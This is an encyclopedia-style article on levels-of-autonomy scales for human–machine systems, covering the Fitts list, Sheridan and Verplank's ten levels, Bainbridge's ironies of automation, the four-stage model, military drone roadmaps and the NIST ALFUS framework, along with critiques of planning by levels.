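# Levels of autonomy as a design framework, and the case for designing human–machine systems instead

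## What a level of autonomy is

A level of autonomy is a step on a scale that describes how people and a machine divide a task. At the bottom of a typical scale a person does all the work, at the top the machine does all of it, and at the levels in between they share it in different ways. Engineers first drew up such a scale in the 1970s for remotely operated undersea equipment. Armed forces, regulators, standards bodies and developers of AI agents have since written their own, and some authors call the same thing a "level of automation". Critics, many of them specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with technical systems), argue that the scales lead designers to improve the machine when they should be designing the machine and its operators as one system.

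### One drone, several functions

Two American military surveillance drones, the Global Hawk and the Gray Eagle, illustrate the terms. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre in War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, they can take off, land and fly from point to point on their own while a person oversees the operation and makes the mission-level decisions. Nobody works a stick or rudder, but people still have to choose what the camera looks at and interpret the pictures.

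Automation is the use of a machine to do something a person could do. The operator enters waypoints, which are positions on a map, and the drone's software automates steering by turning them into a flight path and movements of the controls. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to act within set bounds without a person directing each step. Writers draw the line between the two in different places. For Frizell and colleagues (2024), an autonomous process makes decisions and copes with variation in its surroundings without human help, and it stays independent for longer than an automated process, which has a defined start and end. By that test, a drone that holds a preset course is automated, while one that plans a new route around a storm has some autonomy. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, uses a looser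 test. It counts any capability that people delegate to the machine as autonomous, and the designers set the limits of that capability.

Scharre attributes part of the confusion about autonomy to the word's use for three separate things: who commands whom, how complex the machine is, and what kind of decision it takes over. A toaster and a land mine both work through simple switches and run without human help once set, but their risks are very different. Scales of autonomy mostly grade the command relationship. In one common short scale, a person is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for human input, "on the loop" if the machine carries on while the person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if the person cannot intervene. These grades don't measure how intelligent the machine is or how dangerous its job is.

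Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, uses a finer scale in her slides. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, runs from fully manual work through implementation aiding (the machine carries out what the person has chosen), decision aiding (it offers recommendations) and supervisory control (it runs the function while a person oversees it) to full automation. She grades each function separately. For a drone with capabilities that the Defense Science Board describes, an illustrative grading might look like this:

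| Function | The machine's part | The person's part | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the route | Turns waypoints into a flight path and control movements | Sets the waypoints, watches, can step in | Supervisory control |
| Aiming the camera | Points at a target and tracks it | Chooses the target | Implementation aiding |
| Reading the pictures | None | Watches the raw video | Fully manual |
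| Returning to base after losing its communications link | Flies the aircraft home | None, since no command can reach it | Full automation |

Function allocation is deciding which functions the person performs, which the machine performs and which they share. Each row of the table records one such decision. The decisions interact, because taking steering away from an operator also changes the rest of the job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) begin their argument in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* with the point that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. This is the reason to design and test the whole human–machine system, meaning the people and machines that together produce a result. In the Defense Science Board's account, the system for a small drone carried by soldiers often included two people, one to fly the aircraft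 and one to watch the video.

The person's role in that system depends heavily on situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. An operator who steers the drone by hand knows roughly where it is because they just put it there, while one who oversees an autopilot has to check. Endsley's review *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which the people overseeing a system tend to have less situation awareness, and to be less able to take over, as designers add autonomy and make it more reliable. Reliability is still desirable, but it can leave operators less prepared for the rare failure.

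Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail abruptly outside the conditions its designers had in mind, and resilience is its ability to keep working or adapt in those conditions. A route planner may find the best path for the weather and targets in its model. If a new target appears or the weather worsens, that path may be useless, and the mission then depends on whether the software or the operator notices in time and can respond. According to the Defense Science Board, an algorithm is optimal only for situations that someone has understood or modelled completely, and tuning a system for those situations can make it more brittle in others.

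### Four uses of a scale

People put the same list of levels to quite different work, and much of the dispute comes from running the uses together.

An observer can use a scale to describe who is doing what at a given moment. This is close to its original purpose. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed the first well-known scale in 1978, and Sheridan explains in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. In the drone example, "supervisory control" describes the steering while the drone follows waypoints, but no longer applies once the operator takes over.

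A designer can use a scale to guide function allocation before the machine exists. Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model for this purpose, as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Both sides sometimes oversimplify Sheridan's position. He co-wrote the paper that proposed the model, yet Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as explaining that levels were never intended as "a prescription for designing automation". By 2018 he doubted that function allocation could become a science. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes him as saying that the design of large systems would remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

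Planners can use levels as milestones, so that a programme aims for one level by a certain date and a higher one some years later. Moving to a higher level then counts as progress. But describing a drone as under supervisory control doesn't imply that a higher level would be better, since supervisory control may be the best arrangement for some missions.

Regulators and standards bodies use levels to classify products for law or the public. SAE International's levels of driving automation, a familiar example, help establish what a human driver must still do and which vehicles a rule covers, but they don't set design requirements. A classification needs stable boundaries that a lawyer or a buyer can apply, so it can't be revised each time the work changes, as a description of work in progress must be.

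An objection to one use of levels may therefore not apply to another. EE World lists the common criticism that levels do not identify who is responsible for a system's outcomes. This matters a great deal to a legislator but hardly at all to an experimenter comparing two ways of sharing a task. Similarly, if levels predict operators' performance poorly, a designer has less reason to rely on them, but an observer can still use them to describe a drone's steering.

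### The objection

The case against levels consists of three claims. The Defense Science Board task force made all three in its report when it recommended that the US Department of Defense stop using levels.

One claim is that levels direct designers' attention to the machine. The steps on a scale differ mainly in what the computer does, so a team that works from the scale tends to improve the computer. Suppose engineers want to move the drone's camera from implementation aiding to supervisory control. They will write software that selects and tracks targets, but the new level doesn't prompt them to check whether the operator can see what the software has selected, or why. The task force complained of this neglect and argued that operators will not trust the system without displays confirming that the machine is serving the mission's priorities.

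Robotics researchers often think of autonomy in a similar way. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 papers, of which 235 defined robot autonomy explicitly or implicitly. In 178 of those, autonomy meant the absence of a human operator's involvement. Kim and colleagues object that many such models treat human involvement and robot autonomy as shares of a fixed total, so that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. A swarm of drones can require a great deal from both its operator and its software at once. The survey covers how researchers use the word and does not show whether anyone built a worse robot as a result.

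Critics also claim that levels misdescribe systems in which the division of work between people and machines varies from one function to another and changes over time. The drone in the table has four grades at once, and an operator who takes manual control to circle a building changes one of them mid-flight. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a working group for the US aviation regulator found that several airlines had begun with rigid definitions of levels for their pilots. But pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, in combinations that don't fit a single scale, so the airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

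The obvious fix is to grade each function separately and let the grades change. Endsley's scheme already grades functions separately, and the U.S. Air Force has described a future in which airmen and machines pass control of tasks, or even whole vehicles, back and forth, with many functions at varying levels. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that, with enough separate scales, the scheme becomes more like a catalogue of individual cases and loses the general predictions that were supposed to help designers. Even so, the criticism that levels misdescribe a system applies much more strongly to one label for a whole aircraft than to a label for its steering during one phase of a flight.

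The remaining claim is that planning by levels leaves gaps in what a system can do. A programme might deliver waypoint flight, then automatic landing, then target tracking, and meet every milestone. Each function works in the conditions its designers expected, but no milestone covers what happens when the plan stops fitting the situation and somebody has to notice, replan and redistribute the work. The task force concluded that such roadmaps had produced "specific functions rather than overall resilient capability", with gaps that the services then filled with extra staff. This charge is the most serious and also the hardest to establish, because it is about cause. The same task force also blamed wartime haste, which had put drones into combat before anyone had worked out how to use them or train for them. Separating the effects of planning by levels from those of haste would take evidence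 about particular programmes.

### The defence

One argument for levels of autonomy is that they provide useful vocabulary. Before there were scales, a system could only be called "automated" or "not automated", and neither term fits a drone that flies itself to a place a person has picked. Levels give engineers, operators and officials a short way to describe systems between the two. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, finds such frameworks useful for describing what a system can do, provided the writer states which framework is in use. No single scale is universally adopted, and a level defined for spacecraft may not correspond to anything in a car. Scharre also complains that levels rarely agree, and he gives up on a unified scale for that reason. But careful labelling can reduce this problem, and even Jamieson and Skraaning grant that levels offer an intuitive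 description.

Levels also let designers compare options while the design is still easy to change. Suppose one version of the drone's camera control has the operator pick every target, and another has the software propose targets for the operator to approve. Placing the two on a scale makes the difference explicit and helps designers ask how each would affect the operator's workload, situation awareness and skill. David Kaber, an engineer who has developed scales of this kind, recommends in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) that designers begin with levels to identify feasible allocations and project their outcomes. They would then use other methods, including ones that study how people and machines coordinate, and later test prototypes. This version of the defence treats levels as only the start of the design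 process, which answers much of the complaint that they leave out the human–machine system.

Kaber also argues, more pragmatically, that levels are useful and that human factors researchers should hesitate to discard the best aid they have for designers until a replacement exists. Jamieson and Skraaning, who report this argument in order to dispute it, answer that a model that predicts poorly is not useful in safety-critical work, and that clinging to it delays the search for something better. Each position is reasonable at a different stage. A rough projection may be good enough to decide which two camera designs to prototype, but far from good enough to certify one of them.

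Of the uses of levels, the scientific one depends least on whether they help designers. To learn how automation affects people, an experimenter has to keep the task the same and vary the machine's share of it, and levels provide the conditions to compare. For example, operators can do the same surveillance task with manual, advisory and supervised camera control while the experimenter records their performance, workload and situation awareness, including after the automation fails. Endsley's conundrum concerns what happens as automation increases, so testing it requires a way to rank designs by how much automation they have. Critics of levels also use them in experiments. Skraaning and Jamieson compared four levels of procedure automation with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator.

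A variable that works in the laboratory may still be too crude for design, and some defenders of the models accept that they need revision. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, uses "degree of automation", a measure that rises with the level of automation and as the machine takes over later stages of the task. He argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer some of the doubts about its use in design, several of which Kaber himself had raised.

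## 1951 to 2000: task lists, the ten-level scale and the four-stage model

Engineers used lists comparing people with machines before they had levels of autonomy. In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, which planned equipment for American air traffic control, paid ten psychologists to draw up a research programme on the human side of the system. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, described two options for the board. It could build a fully automatic system and employ people mainly to watch it, or it could leave the main responsibility with human controllers and give them better data, displays and communications. To help the board choose, the psychologists listed how people compared with the machines of the day.

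### The Fitts list

They concluded that people were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large memory, reasoning from particular cases to general principles, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

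Measurements supported some of these entries. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls, far longer than an autopilot would need. The psychologists acknowledged that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

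The list, later nicknamed "MABA-MABA" for "men are better at, machines are better at", became a design method. A designer wrote down a system's functions, looked up whether people or machines did each one better, and assigned them accordingly. Older and colleagues reviewed practitioners' opinions in 1997 and found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for function allocation.

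Fitts and colleagues had been more cautious. They compared people with "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. They thought designers needed much more specific information to settle the best division of labour, and they made studying the relative abilities of people and machines the first objective of the research programme. They also thought each fixed budget probably had its own best combination of people and machines.

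The same chapter comes close to a scale of levels. It describes four possible control systems in order of increasing human participation: fully automatic control, automatic control with human monitors, semi-automatic control in which people perform certain critical functions, and human control with the help of better equipment. The psychologists used these to show the range of possibilities and did not claim all four were equally feasible or desirable.

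The psychologists' firmest advice concerned whole jobs. They doubted that people could watch an automatic system for hours and then take over when it failed, because people with little to do become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who takes over in an emergency also needs to know where the aircraft are and where they were shortly before. The psychologists therefore wanted human tasks to be active and interesting, and they proposed reversing the usual arrangement so that machines monitored people. Equipment could, for instance, prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. On railways, people already kept the traffic moving while relying mainly on automatic machinery to prevent collisions.

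Fitts and colleagues also noted that pilots who relied heavily on an autopilot might lose some of their manual flying skill. A two-column list cannot show these effects, because they depend on what else the person does all day. In 1951, the evidence that people monitor badly was limited and came largely from laboratory work on watchkeeping. Fitts and colleagues still described the claim as a hypothesis to test in places such as power plants and military lookout posts.

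### Jordan's reply

A decade later, Swain and Wohl reviewed the automation of equipment for testing other equipment. They found no adequate systematic method for dividing functions between people and machines, and no real advance on Fitts. The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan opened a short 1963 article with their verdict and asked why so much work had failed.

Jordan's answer was that people and machines are complementary, so comparing them is a mistake. To compare a person with a machine at some task, an engineer has to describe the person's performance in engineering terms, such as speed, accuracy and capacity. But once someone has described a task that precisely, an engineer can, in principle, build a machine to do it better. The comparison will therefore keep favouring the machine, and people will be left with whatever nobody has yet managed to specify. Jordan pointed out that machines are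 consistent but inflexible, and that people are the opposite. He wanted designers to combine these qualities.

Jordan's argument explains why such lists go out of date. Software now recognises patterns and retrieves facts from enormous stores, two abilities that Fitts and his colleagues had put on the human side. The argument is less helpful to designers, who must still decide who does what, because calling humans and machines "complementary" gives them no procedure for deciding. The original list is partly compatible with Jordan's view, since it already pairs human flexibility with mechanical routine. But a designer working from the list gives each function to either the human or the machine, whereas one persuaded by Jordan looks for ways both can contribute to the same function.

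### Ten levels for work under the sea

Engineers working underwater found it hard to avoid sharing control between a person and a computer. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and manipulators that a person controls from a distance, such as an arm on an unmanned submersible. If the vehicle has no cable, its operator usually has to communicate by sound, which carries little data and travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second. A command takes one second to reach a vehicle 1.5 kilometres away, and the reply takes another second. An operator who steers the arm directly under that delay has to make a small movement, stop, and wait to see what happened. A computer on the vehicle can correct the arm's movements immediately, so the operator can specify a goal, such as gripping a handle, and leave the details to the software.

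The US Office of Naval Research sponsored Thomas Sheridan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work on this kind of supervisory control. Engineers elsewhere in the Navy were developing a computer-controlled manipulator for a free-swimming submersible, partly in cooperation with the US Geological Survey. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed undersea vehicles, the tasks of searching for, recovering and handling objects, and models of how operators and computers perform together. Nobody had a fully autonomous robot that could do such work or knew how to build one, and failures at sea were expensive. The practical course was to add modest computer assistance, keep people in charge of planning and the larger decisions, and give computers more of the work as they improved.

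The ten levels described the arrangements between direct control and full automation. Each level applies to one elementary step of decision and action, not to a whole vehicle or mission. The table paraphrases the 1978 wording beside the simplified wording that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000.

| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action |
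| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
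| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The computer acts, then always reports |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The computer acts and reports only if the person asks |
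| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports if it decides that the person should know | The computer acts and reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job, does it, and decides whether to report | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Suppose a submersible is recovering a lost instrument from the seabed, and the next step is to choose where to grip it. At level 2, the computer marks every place the arm could hold. At level 5, it picks one and waits for the operator to agree, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the operator stops it. At level 8, it grips the instrument without waiting and reports where only if the operator asks.

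The example shows that the scale combines several kinds of difference. Near the bottom, the levels differ in who finds and narrows the options. Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the operator says nothing. From 7 to 9, the computer does the same work and only the reporting changes. The numbers put the levels in one order, but they don't measure equal steps, and a rise from 4 to 5 has little in common with a rise from 7 to 8.

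The 2000 rewording made the scale more general and also changed its meaning in places. In 1978, even level 1 ended with a computer carrying out the job, which suits a teleoperator because a machine always has to move the arm. In the 2000 version, level 1 has no computer assistance. At level 6, "plenty of time" became a restricted time, which can leave an operator rushing to cancel a decision instead of thinking about it. The 1978 table also set out what the human and the computer each did during the step, including who requested options, who approved and who started the action. The 2000 version is shorter and mostly describes the computer's behaviour, which makes it easier to remember but also easier to read as a ranking of computers.

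Neither version contains a rule for choosing a level. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected.

### What automation leaves to the operator

The ten levels describe who does what in a single step, but not the condition of the person who may have to intervene later. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, focused on that person in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). She wrote mainly about industrial process plants and took some examples from aircraft. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that produces the direct opposite of what people expect.

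Her argument starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to eliminate them through automation. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer couldn't think how to automate, often with little support for doing them. Usually the job comes down to watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails.

Taking over requires skills that the automation has stopped the operator from practising. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly, so the output oscillates. Physical skills fade without use, and Bainbridge concluded that a formerly expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Manual control is also most likely to be needed when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator should be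 more skilled and less busy than usual but probably won't be.

Operators' knowledge fades as well. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also need time to build a mental picture of what the plant is doing and will probably do next. Some operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts to do this. An operator suddenly called to the controls by an alarm does not have that time and must make decisions with minimal information.

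Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes require operators to keep a written log to make them pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

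A company installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster, and with more information, than a person can. Even an attentive operator therefore cannot check those decisions as they happen, and can judge only whether the results look broadly acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it could be good enough to approve them.

Level 6 of the ten-level scale gives the operator a veto, but the veto is of little use to someone who does not know the plant's current state or has forgotten how it behaves. Two control rooms at the same level of automation could therefore have very different chances of recovering from a failure, depending on what their operators do during the rest of the shift.

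Bainbridge suggested changes to automated plants rather than a return to manual control. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap, and considered a reliable automatic response essential for failures that develop within seconds. For slower failures, she suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. She therefore disagreed with users of the Fitts list who counted "graceful degradation", or getting worse gradually under strain, as a human advantage, since in a machine it makes failures harder to spot. Her last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on operator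 training.

She also reviewed ways for a computer to support a person who stays in control. In an experiment by Chu and Rouse, a computer took over some decisions when the operator fell behind. It stepped in when one other task was waiting if the operator was steering by hand, or three if an autopilot was steering. But Ephrath reported a case in which computer advice made overall performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

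Much of Bainbridge's paper is reasoning from other people's findings, and it contains no measured comparison of one level with another. Experiments supported her point about vigilance, but her suggestion that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would lack, was a concern about the future. Her remedies have also drawn the kind of criticism she started. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony as a solution that makes a problem bigger, and they apply the idea to human factors engineering and its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. Several of Bainbridge's proposals belong to those categories.

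### Endsley and Kaber's four roles

If the effect of automation depends on which parts of a task the person still does, a scale should show those parts. Mica Endsley and David Kaber published such a scale in 1999. It divides a task into four roles: monitoring the state of the system, generating possible courses of action, selecting one, and implementing it. The person, the computer or both can fill each role.

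Endsley and Kaber were thinking of work such as air traffic control, piloting, advanced manufacturing and teleoperation, in which people pursue several goals at once in limited time. Each of their ten levels is a particular combination of the four roles.

| Level | Monitors | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
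| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
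| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

An air traffic controller separating two aircraft would work quite differently at neighbouring levels. With decision support (level 5), the computer lists possible instructions, the controller picks one or thinks of another, and the computer sends it. With blended decision making (level 6), the computer also picks an instruction and sends it if the controller consents, but the controller can still choose something else. In a rigid system (level 7), the controller chooses, but only from the computer's list.

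The table shows more clearly than a bare number how a change of level affects someone's job. It also shows how hard it is to rank such arrangements in a single order. From level 6 to level 7, the person stops generating options but regains sole responsibility for selecting one. From level 3 to level 4, the person begins to share the generation of options with the machine and regains a share of the implementation. Whether either move means "more automation" depends on how one weights each role. Four roles, each filled in one of three ways, give 81 combinations in theory, and the ten levels are a selection from them.

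Endsley and Kaber also used the scale in experiments on a simulated control task. Their results are best considered with the later tests of whether levels predict performance.

### The four-stage model

A year later Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four types, which correspond to four simplified stages in how people handle information: taking it in, making sense of it, deciding and acting. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage, so they described it with a profile of four levels instead of a single number.

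*Information acquisition* is the sensing and registering of data. At a low level, a machine might point a radar at the part of the sky it is scanning. At a moderate level, it might sort incoming data or highlight what seems urgent, as an electronic flight list does when it puts the most urgent flights at the top. At a high level, it filters the data and shows the operator only some of them. Highlighting and filtering can save the same amount of searching, but when the software is wrong about what matters, only filtering removes data the operator needs from the screen.

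*Information analysis* covers prediction and the combination of data. A simple aid might extend an aircraft's track to show where it will be in a few minutes. A more advanced one might combine several measurements into a single value, or help a controller space two streams of traffic approaching converging runways without mentally projecting one path onto the other.

*Decision selection* means choosing among possible actions. It differs from analysis because a choice depends on how good or bad the outcomes would be. Predicting that two aircraft will come too close is analysis, but telling one of them to turn requires judging that the added safety justifies the delay. The ten-level scale fits this stage best, since most of its levels concern options, choices and approval.

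*Action implementation* means carrying out the choice, and its level depends on how much of the physical work the machine does. A controller might pass responsibility for an aircraft to the next sector by voice, or press one key and let the computer complete the transfer.

### How a designer chooses the levels

To apply the model, a designer starts with a function that might be automated, identifies which of the four stages it involves, and proposes a level of automation for each. The proposal then has to pass two rounds of evaluation. If the result is poor at any point, the designer goes back and tries other types or levels of automation.

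The first round uses what Parasuraman and colleagues called primary criteria, and all of them concern the effect on the person:

- **Mental workload.** Automation should reduce it, but a system that is awkward to start or reprogram can add work at the busiest moments.
- **Situation awareness.** People may lose track of changes when a computer makes the decisions that lead to them.
- **Complacency.** Operators of a system that is very reliable, but not perfectly so, may stop checking it and miss its failures.
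- **Skill degradation.** People who no longer make a decision or carry out an action may lose the ability to do so, as Bainbridge had warned.

These criteria can set lower and upper limits on the level. If trials showed that controllers perform better with level 4 decision aids than without any, but perform worse above level 6, the designer would consider only levels 4 to 6 for that function and choose among them in the second round.

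The secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Designers consider reliability again here because frequent machine errors may cancel the benefits found in the first round. An error rate that is tolerable in a system that sorts messages may also be too high for one that steers aircraft. Even when the risk is high, a fully automatic response may be safer than human control if an emergency leaves no time for a person to respond. Designers can also consider how easily the new system fits with existing ones, what it costs, and who would be liable for an accident.

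Parasuraman and colleagues did not offer a formula for turning these considerations into a number, so two competent teams could weigh workload and skill differently and arrive at different profiles. The procedure is useful because it requires each team to show which effects on the operator it considered before choosing a level.

### The air traffic control case

Their worked example was future air traffic control, where growing traffic was putting pressure on controllers and making automation attractive. The recommendations drew on a National Research Council panel that Wickens had chaired. In one situation they considered, an aircraft has to climb through another's altitude in crowded airspace.

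They recommended high levels of automation for information acquisition and analysis, provided that the equipment proved reliable. Computers can collect the positions, heights and intended routes of both aircraft and calculate whether the climb will bring them too close. The controller then has much less tedious mental projection to do but still decides how to respond.

For decision selection, they accepted a high level of automation when the risk was low. In all other situations, the computer should go no further than suggesting a preferred option, which is level 4 in the wording of 2000. It might propose that the climbing aircraft level off below the other, but the controller would decide whether to use that proposal. They were concerned that a controller who merely watched the computer resolve conflicts would be poorly prepared to resolve one without it.

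If designers did adopt a high level of decision automation for risky situations, the recommendation for action implementation was to keep automation at a moderate level. The controller would then still have to act before the instruction reached the pilot, giving them a last chance to catch a mistake.

| Stage | The computer's part in the climbing case | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collects positions, heights and routes | High, if reliable |
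| Information analysis | Projects both paths and identifies the conflict | High, if reliable |
| Decision selection | Suggests an instruction that avoids the conflict | No higher than 4 in risky situations; high where the risk is low |
| Action implementation | Helps to send the instruction | Moderate if the level of decision automation is high despite the risk |

No single level describes this profile usefully. An average of the four would hide the most important decision, which is to automate the early stages heavily and limit automation where the computer would start choosing. The profile also divides the work more neatly than a real display might. A screen that flags a conflict and shows only one altitude as free of traffic is formally an analysis aid, but a busy controller may treat that altitude as the answer.

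### How far the model covers the person as well

The four-stage model partly answers the objection that levels draw attention to the machine. Its primary criteria are all effects on people, so a designer who follows the procedure can't justify a higher level just by showing that the computer can do it. In the air traffic control case, for example, the limit on decision automation comes from what the controller must still know and be able to do. The conditional advice about action implementation also considers two stages together, with human involvement in one making up for its absence in the other.

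The designer is still choosing the machine's share of each stage, though. Parasuraman and colleagues recognised at the outset that automation can impose "new coordination demands" on operators, but coordination is not one of the four primary criteria and enters the evaluation only through its effects, such as extra workload. A designer can learn from a trial that level 4 leaves controllers overworked without learning whether the cause is the level itself, an obscure display, or the computer's habit of making suggestions at a bad moment. Two conflict aids could both be at level 4, with the same place in the profile, and still be very different to work with. One might show why it prefers an instruction and accept the controller's changes, while the other shows only the instruction.

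The model also covers only one operator and one automated system, which simplifies even its own example. The climbing aircraft has a pilot, who may refuse the instruction or ask for another, and the controller in the next sector will soon take over the flight. The levels chosen for one controller's workstation can shift work to these other people, and a designer would notice only by including them in the evaluation.

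## 2000 to 2012: military roadmaps and the case against levels

The ten-level scale described a single step of a task. After 2000, American military researchers wanted to grade whole aircraft and ground vehicles, so planners could state how autonomous a vehicle was and how autonomous its successor should be. The scales they wrote mostly measured the machine. By 2012 the Defense Science Board task force had concluded that planning by levels was harming the systems it was supposed to improve.

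### The Air Force's control levels

In 2002 a team at the Air Force Research Laboratory, led by Bruce Clough, published a set of autonomous control levels for drones. The team was writing software to make decisions that pilots had made, so it looked for measures in the study of human performance. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the team settled on the OODA loop, a military model in which a person observes, orients, decides and acts. The levels ran from 0, for a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10, for a fully autonomous one, and some of the levels in between covered groups of aircraft working together. A fully autonomous drone receives goals from people, turns them into tasks and has the authority to make every decision.

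Clough's levels graded what the aircraft could do, whereas Sheridan and Verplank had graded the interaction between a person and a computer. Clough's approach suited a laboratory choosing what software to develop next, but it was less useful for understanding the operator's job. A drone that gains the ability to fly in formation moves up the scale, but its operator may now be watching six aircraft instead of one.

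### ALFUS and its three axes

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops measurements and standards, began work in 2003 on a framework for unmanned vehicles of every kind. People from more than 20 government organisations attended the first workshop. *Toward a Generic Model for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS)* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2003) described an early version, which sorted levels into three tiers for parts of a vehicle, whole vehicles, and groups of vehicles. The project overlapped with the Air Force's. NIST lists Clough among the contributors, and the group met at his laboratory in October 2004 to draft definitions of several key levels (NIST, *ALFUS Workshop #7 Summary*, 2004).

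After 17 workshops, Huang, Messina and Albus published a three-axis version of the framework in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007). They used a washing machine to explain why one axis is not enough. It runs a whole cycle without human help, but nobody would call it very autonomous, because its job is simple and its environment is predictable. ALFUS therefore rates the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment as well as the machine's independence from people. Tight deadlines, adversaries and the need to collaborate make a mission more complex, while rough terrain, poor visibility and radio interference make an environment more difficult. A machine is more independent when it does more of its own sensing, planning and acting.

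The framework includes reference descriptions for users who want a quick rating:

| Grade | Mission | Environment | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (10) | Several teams collaborate, with all planning in real time | Very little margin for error; the most change and uncertainty | Almost no human interaction |
| High | A team of vehicles collaborates | Fast-changing and adversarial | People set strategic goals and interact 6–35% of the time |
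| Middle | One vehicle does a task | Changing but simple | People set tactical goals, approve decisions and interact 36–65% of the time |
| Low | Part of a vehicle uses a basic skill | Static and simple | People decide, supply waypoints and interact 66–95% of the time |
| Lowest (0) | The simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |

A fuller evaluation breaks the mission into tasks and subtasks. Evaluators score each of the smallest subtasks on several measures, then average the scores upwards until the mission has a rating on each axis. In one example, a vehicle on a reconnaissance mission must move to an observation position. That subtask scores 6 on one measure of mission complexity, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. The combined score is (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) ÷ 2, or 7.8. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2,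 and give about 7.1, so a difference of less than one grade between two vehicles could come from how the scores are averaged. Huang and colleagues had not decided whether weights should add up to a fixed total, and for the time being they allowed only weights of 0 and 1.

The group was also wary of adding up scores on the three axes. A vehicle that scores 5 for mission, 5 for environment and 5 for independence has the same total as one that scores 2, 5 and 8, though an army would use them for different jobs. Most participants thought a single number was too simple. They renamed the framework's central concept "contextual autonomous capability" and kept "level of autonomy" for the independence axis alone.

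### From grades to plans

Huang and colleagues wanted their ratings to help people write requirements as well as describe finished machines. Their main partner was the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which was planning the largest family of military robots in the Department of Defense and expected them to use increasing levels of autonomy. The programme was still doing its systems engineering and needed definitions. Its contractors proposed five levels for the robots, which had not yet been built: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous.

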